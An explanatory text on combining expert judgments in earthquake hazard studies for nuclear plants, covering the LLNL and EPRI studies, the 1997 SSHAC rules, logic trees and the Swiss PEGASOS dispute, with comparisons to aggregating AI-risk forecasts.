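The experts knew least about the strongest shaking, so the percentiles are further apart toward the bottom of the table, and the mean is further from the median. The table uses figures from after LLNL narrowed its uncertainty, so the original gap was wider.

More uncertainty usually raises the estimated hazard. A paper from the engineering firm Bechtel describes an exception in calculations of how soil amplifies shaking. Different soil profiles amplify different frequencies, so averaging over a wider range of profiles can flatten the peak in amplification and lower the estimated hazard.

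Larger uncertainties, though, generally lead engineers to design a plant for stronger shaking, which makes it more expensive, as Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (2026). An expert's stated range can therefore matter as much as the best estimate, even though experts mostly argue about the best estimate.

### The fifth ground-motion expert

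A mean can also be high because one expert's estimate is much higher than the others. Suppose four of five experts put the annual chance of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000, and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 21 in 100,000, and 96% of it comes from the fifth expert.

In the next table, the fifth expert's estimate varies while the other four stay at 10 per million years. The table includes the geometric mean, which nearly equals the equally weighted logarithmic pool when probabilities are this small.

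| Fifth expert, per million years | Median | Geometric mean | Mean | Fifth expert's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 28 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 208 | 96% |

If one expert's risk estimate is a hundred times lower than the others', the mean falls by only a fifth, but an estimate a hundred times higher raises it about twentyfold. A low outlier has more effect in a logarithmic pool, as it did with the skeptical AI forecasters.

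LLNL's fifth ground-motion expert was like this. When DOE needed hazard estimates for its own sites, it found that this expert dominated some of LLNL's fractiles. DOE concluded that nobody should use those fractiles to set design shaking, and that LLNL's mean curve might not be realistic.

For DOE, Cornell started from the medians, which were the most stable results, and scaled them up by a single factor for uncertainty. He took the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median in each study and calculated the factor from the geometric average of the two ratios. DOE called the result a pseudo-mean.

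DOE then had to decide whether to include the fifth expert in the calculation. One draft of the guidelines left the expert out, and a later draft put the expert back in. In comments that DOE printed with the guidelines, a reviewer objected that putting the expert back raised the design acceleration by about 25% to 40%. Around 0.2g on a curve like the Arkansas mean, doubling the acceleration cuts the annual frequency about fourfold, so that increase corresponds to a frequency 1.6 to 2 times as high. The effect on LLNL's own mean was probably larger, because the pseudo-mean drew partly on EPRI's results, which didn't involve the fifth expert.

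Excluding an expert after seeing the results is hard to defend, because an analyst could do the same with any inconvenient expert. But if every expert keeps equal weight, one bad input can determine the answer. Another reviewer questioned how numerical manipulations of the two sets of curves could support a design when both the geological inputs and the treatment of uncertainty seemed to have problems.

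### What the second round of interviews changed

LLNL went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993. In the 1980s it had sent them questionnaires, and for seismicity it had asked for the two constants in the standard formula for how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur:

log N = a − b × magnitude

Here N is the expected number of earthquakes, a sets the overall level, and b sets how quickly that number falls as magnitude rises. LLNL also asked the experts how uncertain they were about a and b. Their answers led to enormous ranges for the expected number of large earthquakes, which matter a great deal for nuclear plants.

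To see why, suppose an expert thinks that b lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If the analyst holds a fixed, the estimated number of magnitude 7 earthquakes varies by a factor of 10^(0.2 × 7), or about 25. But a sets the rate at magnitude zero, which the expert knows little about. If the expert is instead confident about the rate at magnitude 4, where there are more records, the same range for b makes the number at magnitude 7 vary by a factor of only 10^(0.2 × 3), or about 4.

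In the new interviews, LLNL met each expert in person and asked directly about earthquake rates at two magnitudes, one small and one large. The experts could look at curves based on the earthquake record and at what their earlier answers implied. LLNL similarly changed its ground motion questions to ask for the shaking at given magnitudes and distances, such as 10 kilometers from a magnitude 5 earthquake.

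The seismicity experts hardly changed their preferred values, but they gave much narrower ranges. With the new inputs from both groups, LLNL's mean estimates at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. In preliminary results for Savannah River, a DOE site in South Carolina, the reduction was about a factor of eight.

LLNL also tested the two sets of new inputs separately. The seismicity inputs alone reduced the mean at 0.2g by a factor of about five. The ground-motion inputs alone reduced it by up to a factor of ten at some sites but made almost no difference at others, so the fifth expert can't explain all of the original gap between LLNL and EPRI. Much of the gap came from how LLNL had asked all eleven seismicity experts about their uncertainty.

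Researchers spent several years trying to explain the gap. In 1987 LLNL traced it to technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake that each study counted and whether it corrected for local soil. The National Research Council panel observed that this explained why the answers differed, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Once LLNL changed its questions, the difference in means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. The panel considered the problem solved, but Budnitz and colleagues, the committee that the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up to write better rules, thought that nobody had fully explained the differences.

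The narrower ranges aren't necessarily more accurate. The experts felt more comfortable with the new questions, and LLNL checked their answers against historical earthquakes, but the record contains few large ones. The experts also answered the new questions knowing what their first answers had implied. The new procedure removed ranges the experts had never meant to give, which is a good reason to prefer it but doesn't show that the new ranges are wide enough.

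In its new ground-motion procedure, LLNL pooled the five experts' estimates into one composite model. It also tested running each expert's model as a separate branch, which did not give a different hazard. The composite kept the spread of the experts' estimates, whereas the plain averages in the three-step example replaced each pair of views with one number.

### What the regulators did with two answers

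In 1991 the NRC asked plant operators to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes and other external events. The two studies ranked the sites similarly, so the NRC could use both to sort plants into groups for more or less demanding reviews without deciding which study's absolute numbers were right. Of 75 reports that operators submitted, 45 used a margin method, which tests whether a plant could survive one specified earthquake and needs no estimate of how often that earthquake happens. Another 28 used a seismic PRA, which does need absolute numbers, and for these the NRC's guidance told operators to use the mean curves from both studies.

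The NRC needed a single rule for new plants. Regulatory Guide 1.165 (1997) based it on medians, where the LLNL and EPRI studies agreed best, so that one reference value could work with either study. The NRC calculated the annual chance that shaking would exceed what the plant was built to withstand at each of 29 existing sites. From these chances it derived a median reference value of 1 in 100,000 a year. A new plant had to withstand the shaking that had this annual chance of being exceeded on its own site's median curve.

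By 2004, new work by the US Geological Survey suggested that the reference value, recalculated for the same 29 sites, would be six or seven times higher, mostly because of better ground-motion models, according to NRC's *Issue 199*. This change was larger than the typical gap between the LLNL and EPRI medians. The two studies had agreed partly because they relied on the same knowledge of the time, so both could be wrong together.

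It also exposed a weakness in tying the rule to existing plants. The NRC could either keep the old value, which would require new plants to be much safer than the plants the standard was based on, or raise it to match the new estimates, which would relax the rule just as the hazard was starting to look worse.

Regulatory Guide 1.208, which followed in 2007, uses the mean hazard curve and an absolute target. Designers start with the shaking that has a mean annual frequency of 1 in 10,000. They increase it where the hazard curve falls slowly, because stronger shaking is not much rarer there. This is meant to keep the mean annual chance of significant permanent deformation in the plant's structures to about 1 in 100,000. DOE had already changed its approach, and its *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (1995) requires the mean curve for design.

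### The argument over means and fractiles

Using the mean brings back the problem of outliers. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer, two earthquake hazard specialists, argued in 2005 that regulators should instead choose a fractile that reflects how confident they want to be. For instance, 85% of the weighted estimates fall below the 85th percentile. The mean doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence. In the five-expert example it is higher than four of the five estimates, and at the Arkansas plant it moves closer to the 85th percentile as the shaking gets stronger.

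Their main complaint was that the mean is highly sensitive to the most severe branches, according to *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, 2014). Douglas and colleagues found that the mean and median were far apart in the most elaborate hazard studies but generally similar in a less detailed study of Europe. The elaborate studies often include more extreme alternatives, so an analyst who works harder to cover every defensible view can end up with a higher mean, even if nobody has learned that earthquakes are more frequent.

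Robin McGuire, Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean later the same year. As with the linear pool, the mean is the probability of the event if the weights express how likely each branch is to be right. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety needs that number, and a median would leave out the possibility that the fifth expert is right.

Means can also be added, which matters when a plant faces several hazards. Suppose a plant faces four independent hazards, and the five experts give the estimates in the example for each one.

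| | One hazard, per million years | Four hazards, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 208 | 832 |
| Median | 10 | 1,030 |

The median of the total is 1,030 because there is a 59% chance that the pessimistic estimate is right for at least one of the four hazards. A regulator who added the hazards' medians would get 40, which is about 25 times too low.

The defense of the mean depends on the weights being real probabilities, so Keith's objection to weighting by headcount applies here too. It also applies to a fractile, which uses the same weights, but a fractile is less sensitive to how extreme the highest estimate is.

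The median worked fairly well for LLNL and EPRI because many of the estimates lay near the middle. When AI forecasters split into two camps, almost no forecasts lie there. In the 2023 exchange, the median of all 22 final forecasts is 2.2%, which nobody forecast. It is halfway between the forecasts of the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant. When the camps are evenly matched, the median depends heavily on who takes part. Without two of the skeptics, it would have fallen among the concerned participants' forecasts.

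OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which break down the results of the 2023 US national earthquake model, warn that outlier branches can still dominate the average. For example, the model includes five alternative accounts of how the earth's crust deforms. On average across the map, four of them give a hazard within 1% of the overall mean, while the fifth gives one 11% higher. OpenSHA publishes maps of the ratio between the mean and the median, and of how much the mean would change without each branch, so readers can check whether one branch is responsible for the result at a given place.

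## The 1997 rules for one weighted hazard model

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993 in response to the gap between the LLNL and EPRI results. Its seven members, including Cornell, published their rules for hazard studies in 1997. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that studies of the same sites had differed mainly because analysts followed different procedures, not because of technical differences. The rules therefore deal mostly with how to run a study. A study that follows them produces a single weighted model, whose weights should represent the range of views among informed specialists.

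The committee found several faults in earlier studies. Often nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result, and the experts spent too little time discussing the issues face to face. Some experts argued for their own models while others tried to judge every model fairly, and the analysts treated both kinds of answer alike. Sponsors fixed the weights before seeing any answers. In LLNL's second round of interviews, asking the questions differently sharply reduced the mean estimates, which supports the committee's diagnosis. But the committee chose not to trace the errors in either study, so its case rests largely on its members' experience.

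The committee also set a test for its own work, which is that separate groups following the rules should get results that overlap within their ranges of uncertainty. The test measures consistency, not accuracy, and wide ranges make it easier to pass.

### Four levels of study

Few questions justify a large panel of experts, so the rules define four levels of study.

| Level | How the study gathers views | Who judges the competing models |
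|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator reads the literature and draws on experience | The integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts people who have proposed models or know the site | The integrator |
| 3 | The integrator also brings these people together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | A technical facilitator/integrator leads a panel of experts through a series of meetings | Each panel member, with the facilitator/integrator combining their judgments |

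An integrator can be one person or a small team. The committee expected the Level 4 role to need two or three people, because it requires someone who knows the subject as well as the panel does and someone who can elicit probabilities. At every level the integrator is responsible for the result and can't blame the experts for it.

A study can also use different levels for different questions. Budnitz and colleagues give the example of a bridge in southeastern Illinois. A Level 1 study could take most of the inputs from earlier hazard studies. But one geologist might claim that traces in the ground show large earthquakes every 250 to 500 years. If the bridge were important enough, the project leader could run a Level 3 study on that claim alone, with a workshop where other specialists challenge the geologist's evidence.

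The goal at every level is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would have if it did the study itself. This means the model should capture the community's central estimate, how its views spread around that estimate, and how far they extend.

### From advocate to evaluator

The rules separate the roles that experts play. A proponent argues for a particular model, and a resource expert supplies knowledge of a data set or a method. An evaluator judges how credible each model is, including any of their own. The same person can be a proponent at one time and an evaluator at another, provided that everyone knows which role applies.

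The rules mainly require panel members to stop arguing for a model and describe the range of views that informed specialists would hold. At Level 4 they do this in two stages. Each member first gives a personal estimate and a range of uncertainty, after considering all the models and hearing the other members. Each then estimates what the whole community would say if everyone had seen the same data and joined the same discussions. In the second stage, a member can say that their own estimate is lower than the community's average would be, and explain why.

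Organizers can enforce this. For an earthquake study of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organizers chose only experts who were willing to give up the role of proponent. They could remove anyone who backed one model to the exclusion of all others, kept arriving unprepared, or was hostile to colleagues. A committed advocate could still argue for a model before the panel but could not help set its weight.

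This keeps one stubborn person from dominating the result. It also favors people who are comfortable spreading their belief over several models, even though an expert who thinks only one model fits the evidence may have good reasons.

The 1997 rules set out seven steps for a Level 4 study, from choosing the questions and the experts to documenting the result. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) organizes the work around three workshops:

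1. The first workshop identifies the issues that matter most to the result and the data that bear on them.
2. In the second, participants examine alternative interpretations of those data. The evaluators then build a preliminary model in working meetings, and analysts calculate the hazard from it.
3. The third workshop gives the evaluators feedback on how their choices affect the hazard, so that they can revise the model before the final calculation.

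The feedback addresses the problem in LLNL's first round, when experts didn't see what their answers implied for large earthquakes. The early meetings also matter because people who seem to disagree may have understood the question differently. Budnitz and colleagues report that this was a major source of apparent disagreement in a series of European risk assessment exercises.

For Level 4 studies, the committee strongly advised sponsors to have reviewers follow the procedure from the start. Reviewers can then correct a fault early, whereas those who see only a finished draft may find one that would require repeating much of the work. However, reviewers who take part throughout may lose some of their independence.

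### Agreement about the range of views

The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus.

| Type | What all the experts accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same model, or the same value for an input |
| 2 | The same probability distribution, as each expert's own belief |
| 3 | A distribution that represents the panel as a group |
| 4 | A distribution that represents the whole scientific community |

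The rules aim for the fourth type, which the committee considered potentially the easiest to reach. The committee drew its evidence from its own workshops on ground motion. After long discussions, the experts still disagreed about which single model they would use, but when the organizers asked them to spread weights over all the models, their weights were remarkably similar.

A Type 4 consensus leaves the scientific question open. Two seismologists can accept the same distribution as a fair summary of views in their field while each still believes the other is wrong. The distribution also describes a hypothetical community whose members have all seen the full data and joined the discussions. Most specialists have done neither, so nobody can check the panel's answer by polling them.

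The concerned and skeptical AI forecasters might reach a consensus of this kind, since each camp could describe the other's arguments well. They could agree that the distribution has one cluster near 20% and another near 0.1%. Agreeing on the size of the clusters would probably be harder, because a concerned forecaster may expect well-informed people to become more worried, and a skeptic may expect the opposite. They would also have to decide who belongs to the community, since AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates in the 2022 tournament.

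### A small logic tree

Hazard analysts often put the weighted alternatives into a logic tree. The tree below uses invented numbers and extends the earlier example of a magnitude 6 earthquake 50 kilometers from a plant. Its first fork is for how often earthquakes happen, and its second is for how strongly they shake the plant.

- Source model A has one such earthquake every 2,000 years on average, and gets a weight of 60%. Source model B has one every 500 years, and gets 40%.
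- Ground-motion model 1 gives each earthquake a 4% chance of shaking the plant at more than 0.2g, and gets a weight of 70%. Ground-motion model 2 gives it a 20% chance, and gets 30%.

Each path through the tree is a complete hazard model. Its weight is the product of the weights along the path, and its result is the earthquake rate times the chance of strong shaking.

| Path | Weight | Times per million years that shaking exceeds 0.2g | Weight × result |
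|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 1 | 42% | 20 | 8.4 |
| A, then 2 | 18% | 100 | 18.0 |
| B, then 1 | 28% | 80 | 22.4 |
| B, then 2 | 12% | 400 | 48.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **96.8** |

The mean is about 97 per million years, or roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, the frequency designers start from under Regulatory Guide 1.208. The median is 80, because the path with a result of 20 has less than half the weight, and the paths with results of 20 and 80 together have 70%. The results range from 20 to 400, and their standard deviation of about 117 is larger than the mean. The path with a result of 400 has only 12% of the weight but contributes half of the mean.

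When the uncertainty is this large, Budnitz and colleagues advise showing the decision maker all the results with their weights, as the table does, not only the average. A real study has far more paths, so analysts usually show the mean and several fractiles instead.

All four paths are reasonable views here, because an expert's opinion about how often earthquakes happen implies little about their opinion on how the ground shakes. The AI camps' answers at different steps are correlated, so some paths in a tree for them would be combinations of answers that nobody believes.

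A logic tree can handle this if the weights at the second fork depend on the choice at the first. Suppose the two models at each fork have equal weights. If the two choices are independent, the mean is 150 per million years. If everyone who favors source model B also favors ground-motion model 2, and everyone who favors A favors 1, the two mixed paths get zero weight and the mean rises to 210. The average weight on each model is the same in both cases, so an analyst who asks only for those weights can't tell which mean is right.

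### Equal weights and outlying experts

In a Level 4 study, the weights in the tree can come from several evaluators. If three evaluators give source model B weights of 20%, 40% and 60%, an integrator who treats the evaluators equally gives it 40%. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) stress in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, their own summary of the method, that the equal weights apply to the evaluators and not to the models. An evaluator can still give a poor model very little weight.

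The committee preferred equal weights because they spare the integrator from having to say who the best expert is. It thought that they were justified only under certain conditions:

- The experts must either rely on separate evidence, which is almost impossible in a small field, or depend on one another to about the same degree. Giving everyone the same data and models helps to achieve the second.
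- They must be equally credible as evaluators.
- Together they must be a fair sample of the larger community.

Earlier studies often used equal weights without checking these conditions. Under the 1997 rules, the integrator runs the meetings so that the experts come to meet the conditions, and uses unequal weights only in the rare case where this fails.

One reason to depart from them is that an expert is an outlier, which the committee defined as someone whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. The committee's example was an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest grade on the intensity scale would strike throughout a large region of the United States.

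With equal weights, an outlier on a panel of five gets one fifth of the total weight. If the integrator cuts that weight because the estimate looks wrong, the integrator's own opinion replaces the panel's. The committee proposed asking how many specialists in the wider community would agree with the outlier. If the outlier concedes that only one specialist in a hundred holds that view, the fair weight is one hundredth.

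This matters a lot in the earlier example, where four experts estimate 10 events per million years and the fifth estimates 1,000.

| Weight on the fifth expert | Reason for the weight | Mean, per million years | Fifth expert's share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | One of five panel members | 208 | 96% |
| 1/9 | Each of the other four stands for two specialists | 120 | 93% |
| 1/100 | The only one in a community of a hundred | 20 | 50% |

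The 1/9 comes from an argument in the committee's report. If the panel gained four members, each sharing the view of one of the four typical experts, the fifth expert would still be alone in their view, on a panel of nine.

Even with a weight of one hundredth, the outlier contributes half of the mean. Raising the weight to one fifth increases the mean tenfold, so the integrator needs a good estimate of how many specialists share the outlying view, but usually has only the panel's guess.

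In practice, correcting for outliers under these rules will also tend to lower the estimated hazard. Budnitz and colleagues see no need to reduce an expert's weight where this wouldn't change the final answer, which avoids some arguments. But they note that an unusually low estimate rarely changes the mean much, so integrators will mostly reduce the weights of experts with high estimates.

In rare cases the integrator can drop fixed weights. The committee called this "weighing" instead of "weighting". For example, two experts might give different probability curves for the same quantity because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it is irrelevant. Equal weights would produce a curve halfway between them. The integrator might instead decide that the evidence is probably irrelevant to very low values but can't be dismissed for moderate ones, and draw a curve that neither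 expert gave. The experts can object, and the integrator must publish both original curves and the reasons for the new one.

This resembles the AI camps' disagreement over how much a theoretical argument should count. But weighing gives the integrator a lot of power. The committee insisted that the integrator isn't a "super-expert" with the final say on the science, yet deciding which evidence is relevant is a scientific judgment. That judgment isn't neutral even when the integrator documents the reasons for it, though the documentation lets others check it.

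### What a weight means

The 40% weight on source model B could mean at least three things: the probability that B is right, a rating of B's quality, or the share of specialists who favor B. The arithmetic of the logic tree is the same in each case, but the mean of 97 is the expected number of events only if the weight is the probability that B is right.

For the weights to be probabilities of being right, exactly one of the listed models must be right. Weights that add up to 100% leave no room for the possibility that A and B are both wrong. Analysts also know that their models are simplifications. Budnitz and colleagues describe a zone in which earthquakes are equally likely everywhere as a mathematical approximation, not a physical feature of the earth. More modestly, B's weight could be the probability that B is the closest approximation in the tree, but then the tree must contain at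 least one model close enough to be useful.

Marks for merit have a different problem. Suppose an analyst gives A six points and B four, which produces the weights of 60% and 40%. A colleague then adds a near copy of A, which also gets six points. B now has four of the sixteen points, so its weight falls to 25% and the mean falls from 97 to 77, even though nobody has learned anything about earthquakes. If the weights were probabilities, A and its copy would have to share A's 60%.

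The third meaning is closest to the committee's stated aim of representing the community, but it is open to Keith's objection to weighting by headcount. The committee answered that policymakers need the composite judgment of the informed community, not that of any one expert or panel. This is a good reason to consider the result legitimate, but it is a reason to think it accurate only if the community's opinions are well founded, which is hard to check for rare events.

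Budnitz and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. They ask integrators to represent the community's views, but they take the 85th percentile curve to mean that "we are 0.85 confident" that the true hazard curve lies below it. They also mention that, under certain assumptions, weights can reflect how accurately each model forecasts.

The experts may not know which meaning applies to their weights. In a study of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a group of experts gave weights to five pressures at which the reactor's containment building might fail. Budnitz and colleagues quote the study's account that each reviewer understood the question somewhat differently. A weight could have meant either the probability that the building has a particular failure pressure or the fraction of times it would fail at that pressure. The group eventually decided that the random variation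 was small and left it out.

A modeler who combines the views of different AI camps would need to settle what the weights mean before asking anyone for them. Two participants could both give the skeptics 50% while answering different questions, if one does so because half of the forecasters are skeptics and the other because the evidence seems evenly balanced.

### The 1997 review and the new target

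The National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work liked the idea of a technical facilitator/integrator and how the committee had tried it out in two ground-motion workshops. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions* (1997), the panel said the rules' most important message was to select experts carefully and guide their discussions skillfully. The experts agreed broadly by the end of the second workshop, and the panel therefore saw a chance to develop a standard ground-motion model for the eastern United States, so later studies wouldn't need to collect these judgments again.

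The panel was less sure about the second stage of the elicitation, because it doubted that experts can assess the views of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. The method relies on those assessments to justify giving an outlier a hundredth of the weight instead of a fifth.

The panel also thought that some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data warranted. It advised analysts to treat the committee's formulas for combining experts' views as examples, and suggested that combining the views by judgment might be at least as valid. In 1995 the panel had asked the committee to document how it had drawn its lessons from earlier studies, and the panel complained that the final report still lacked those details.

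The NRC later changed how it described the target. Its 2012 guidance has a section on "the center, body, and range of the informed technical community". The corresponding section of its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is about the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". Kevin Coppersmith, a member of the original committee, helped write the 2018 guidance, as did Bommer, who had argued in 2005 for using fractiles instead of the mean.

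If evaluators take the new wording literally, they no longer have to guess what absent colleagues would think. They can decide whether a model belongs in the tree by whether the data support it, however popular it is. The argument from one expert in a hundred is also much weaker, because the number of supporters doesn't show whether an interpretation is defensible.

The new target still requires someone to decide what counts as defensible. In a hazard study, the evaluators decide this with peer reviewers overseeing them, and most of them share standards for judging geological evidence. The AI camps disagree about the standards for judging evidence on AI risk. A skeptic might reject a long theoretical argument for catastrophe as indefensible, while a concerned researcher might say the same of the assumption that the world will keep changing slowly. Even if both views were accepted as defensible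 and included in the tree, that wouldn't determine how much weight each should get.

### The conditions behind the method

Budnitz and colleagues believed that their procedure would also work for volcanoes, floods, nuclear plant safety and climate change. Analysts soon used it to assess the volcanic hazard at a site in Nevada. The NRC's 2018 guidance draws on seismic studies in Canada, South Africa, Spain, Japan and Switzerland. The Swiss study was the most disputed use of the method. These studies all had several things that AI risk modelers mostly lack.

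The seismologists worked from the same maps and records, even when they interpreted a fault or an old earthquake differently. The committee endorsed the standard hazard equation for all but uncommon cases, so the experts could disagree about earthquake rates and ground shaking without also disagreeing about how to combine them. AI risk modelers have no agreed equation. A logic tree can include branches with different structures, but the evaluators would first have to agree on what those structures are and how to compare their results.

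The full method is also expensive. In the 1990s the committee thought sponsors of the most important studies could afford a million dollars or more for a hazard analysis and the science behind it. The National Research Council panel expected only major critical facilities to use the full version. Level 4 experts need time for background reading, several meetings and individual interviews, and sponsors have to pay the peer reviewers too.

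In return for the cost, the committee wanted the results to stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared. An AI risk model would probably need revising much sooner, because AI systems can change a great deal within a year. In later guidance, the NRC set rules for deciding when to refine, revise or replace a hazard study, but it assumed that much of the old study would usually remain valid.

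Finally, a regulator has to be willing to use the result. American regulations require the owner of a proposed nuclear plant to address the uncertainty in its earthquake estimates through an appropriate analysis, such as a probabilistic one. In 1997 the committee didn't know whether the NRC would use studies that followed the committee's rules. The NRC has since accepted the method for the hazard analysis in Regulatory Guide 1.208, so a plant owner who pays for a study knows roughly what the regulator will expect. An AI developer who ran a similar study under the European code of practice would still have to guess whether it counted as state of the art.

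## The Swiss nuclear plant study and the dispute over it

Switzerland was the site of the first full trial of the 1997 rules in Europe. Between 2000 and 2004, the owners of the country's nuclear plants paid for a Level 4 study of the earthquake hazard at their four sites, known by its German acronym PEGASOS. The regulator accepted that the study had followed the rules, but a risk analyst at one of the plants publicly attacked its results. The owners then paid for a second study to narrow the uncertainty. The regulator rejected part of that study and in 2016 set the hazard levels itself, using a combination of models that no expert panel had put together.

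### Twenty-one experts, four sites

The regulator, now called ENSI, ordered new hazard estimates in 1999 because the existing national study dated from 1975. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites (PEGASOS Project)* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004) describes how the project divided the problem. Norman Abrahamson and Kevin Coppersmith led the expert panels as facilitator/integrators, and both had appeared earlier in the American debates.

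| Part of the model | What the experts estimated | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Where earthquakes occur, how often, and how large they can be | Four teams |
| Ground motion | How strongly rock shakes at a given magnitude and distance | Five experts |
| Site response | How the soil under each plant changes the shaking | Four experts |

The study used 21 experts, according to *Case Studies in Switzerland* (Klügel, 2005). Pairing every source team with every ground-motion expert gives 20 versions of the hazard on rock, and adding the four site experts gives 80 versions on soil. Each version was itself a large logic tree. One source team's tree had nine levels of decisions (Wiemer, García-Fernández and Burg, 2009, *Development of a seismic source model*). With only two options at each level, that team's part of the model would have 512 paths. To make the calculation manageable, the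 analysts merged branches, which they called pinching, and set limits on the loss of accuracy.

For shaking with a mean annual frequency of 1 in 10,000, the 85th percentile of the hazard on rock was 20 times the 15th percentile. The factor was 30 in the Yucca Mountain study, the only earlier Level 4 study of earthquake hazard. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 20 puts the mean at about 2.8 times the median.

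PEGASOS also gave a higher hazard than earlier studies of the same sites. Abrahamson and colleagues attributed this mainly to chance variation in shaking, which the earlier studies had not properly included. Earthquakes of the same size at the same distance shake a site by different amounts. Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake strikes near a plant every 2,000 years on average and typically shakes it at 0.1g. If the standard deviation of the shaking is 0.6 in natural logarithms, about 12% of these earthquakes will exceed 0.2g, or 62 per million years. An analyst who assumes that every one produces exactly 0.1g will find no chance of exceeding 0.2g.

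With this correction, the old results were similar to the new ones. If that is right, most of the increase had little to do with how the project combined its experts' opinions.

### Where the spread came from

The models of typical ground motion contributed most to the spread, and the source models contributed much less. Small earthquakes in Switzerland shake the ground less than small earthquakes elsewhere in Europe, and the experts had to decide whether this was also true of large ones, with almost no Swiss recordings of them. For sites on soil, the largest uncertainty at low levels of shaking was how much the soil would amplify it. At high levels, uncertainty about the maximum shaking that soil can transmit also mattered. Most of the hazard from very strong shaking, around 0.7g, came from earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 within 20 kilometers of a plant.

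Analysts can also divide the spread by person:

total variance = average variance within each expert's estimates + variance between the experts' averages

In PEGASOS, each expert's own uncertainty contributed more to the total uncertainty than the differences between experts did. Abrahamson and colleagues considered this a good result because it suggested that each expert had tried to account for the wider community's views. But the rules required every expert to describe the same community, so some similarity was to be expected. That similarity is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

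The AI forecasters of 2023 show the opposite pattern. Even if each of them had been as uncertain as the whole Swiss model was about rock, the gap between the two camps' medians, weighted equally, would account for about three quarters of the total variance on a logarithmic scale. PEGASOS therefore tested the SSHAC method on a much milder disagreement than the one AI risk modelers face.

### Klügel's objections and the replies

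Jens-Uwe Klügel worked at the Gösgen plant, whose owners would have to pay for any strengthening that a higher hazard required. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005), he argued that the method can greatly overestimate the hazard in regions with few earthquakes, because uncertainties can accumulate without limit. He reported that the preliminary results had failed all of his benchmark tests.

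Ten specialists answered Klügel in the same journal. Three of them, Abrahamson, Coppersmith and Gabriel Toro, had helped write the PEGASOS report, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. In *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) objected that his benchmark tests were just separate hazard calculations with different and often questionable assumptions, and so were not validation. A mismatch between two models doesn't show which is wrong. That reply deals with the tests, but Klügel's case also rested on more general arguments.

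One objection is that combining opinions doesn't produce evidence. Klügel (2005), in *Expert Judgement Methods*, wrote that a widely shared belief can still be false, and that engineers should use expert judgment only where someone could, at least in principle, compare it with observations. He took this requirement from Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment. The requirement is nearly impossible to meet in practice for the final hazard estimate. If an event has an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 at each of four sites, there is only a 2% chance of seeing it at any of them in 50 years. A weaker requirement, that the inputs be checked, is easier to meet, since geologists can compare an estimated earthquake rate with historical records and with traces of old earthquakes in the ground. ENSI later used such a comparison against the second study.

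The 1997 committee expected a Level 4 study's facilitators to include someone who could turn experts' beliefs into consistent probabilities. This counts against another claim in his lecture, that the SSHAC rules don't require anyone with that skill.

The accumulation of uncertainties is a stronger point. In the slides, Klügel blames an incorrect way of combining the inputs and criticizes the separation of ground motion from site effects. That separation can lead analysts to count the same variation twice. Ground-motion models draw on recordings from many stations, so part of their scatter comes from differences in the soil under those stations. A study that models the soil under the plant separately should remove that part.

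Suppose the total scatter has a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms, and the part due to differences between sites has a standard deviation of 0.4. Variances add, so the scatter at a single site is √(0.7² − 0.4²), or about 0.57. The chance of shaking more than four times the typical level is then 0.8%, but an analyst who includes the site differences will get 2.4%.

In its 2004 review of PEGASOS, the regulator found that the overall spread might be somewhat too wide, mainly because the project had asked experts about rock and soil separately. ENSI (2015) repeats this finding in its review of the second study, and says that study's new model of scatter avoids double counting. Klügel was therefore partly right about the problem, but analysts could fix it within a logic tree, so it doesn't count against the SSHAC method as a whole.

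He also thought that the results conflicted with the earthquake record. In his slides, he complained that most of the risk came from undetectable earthquake sources near the plants, and suggested that the experts may have set the maximum magnitudes too high. He also noted that Switzerland has no historical earthquake above magnitude 5.5 outside a few areas, such as Basel and the Valais. But if a large earthquake strikes an area every 3,500 years on average, a thousand-year record has a 75% chance of containing none. The refinement project later showed that excavations near Basel supported earthquake rates like those in PEGASOS. Klügel's complaint about ground-motion models imported from the United States is harder to dismiss, because the project team itself named ground motion as the largest uncertainty.

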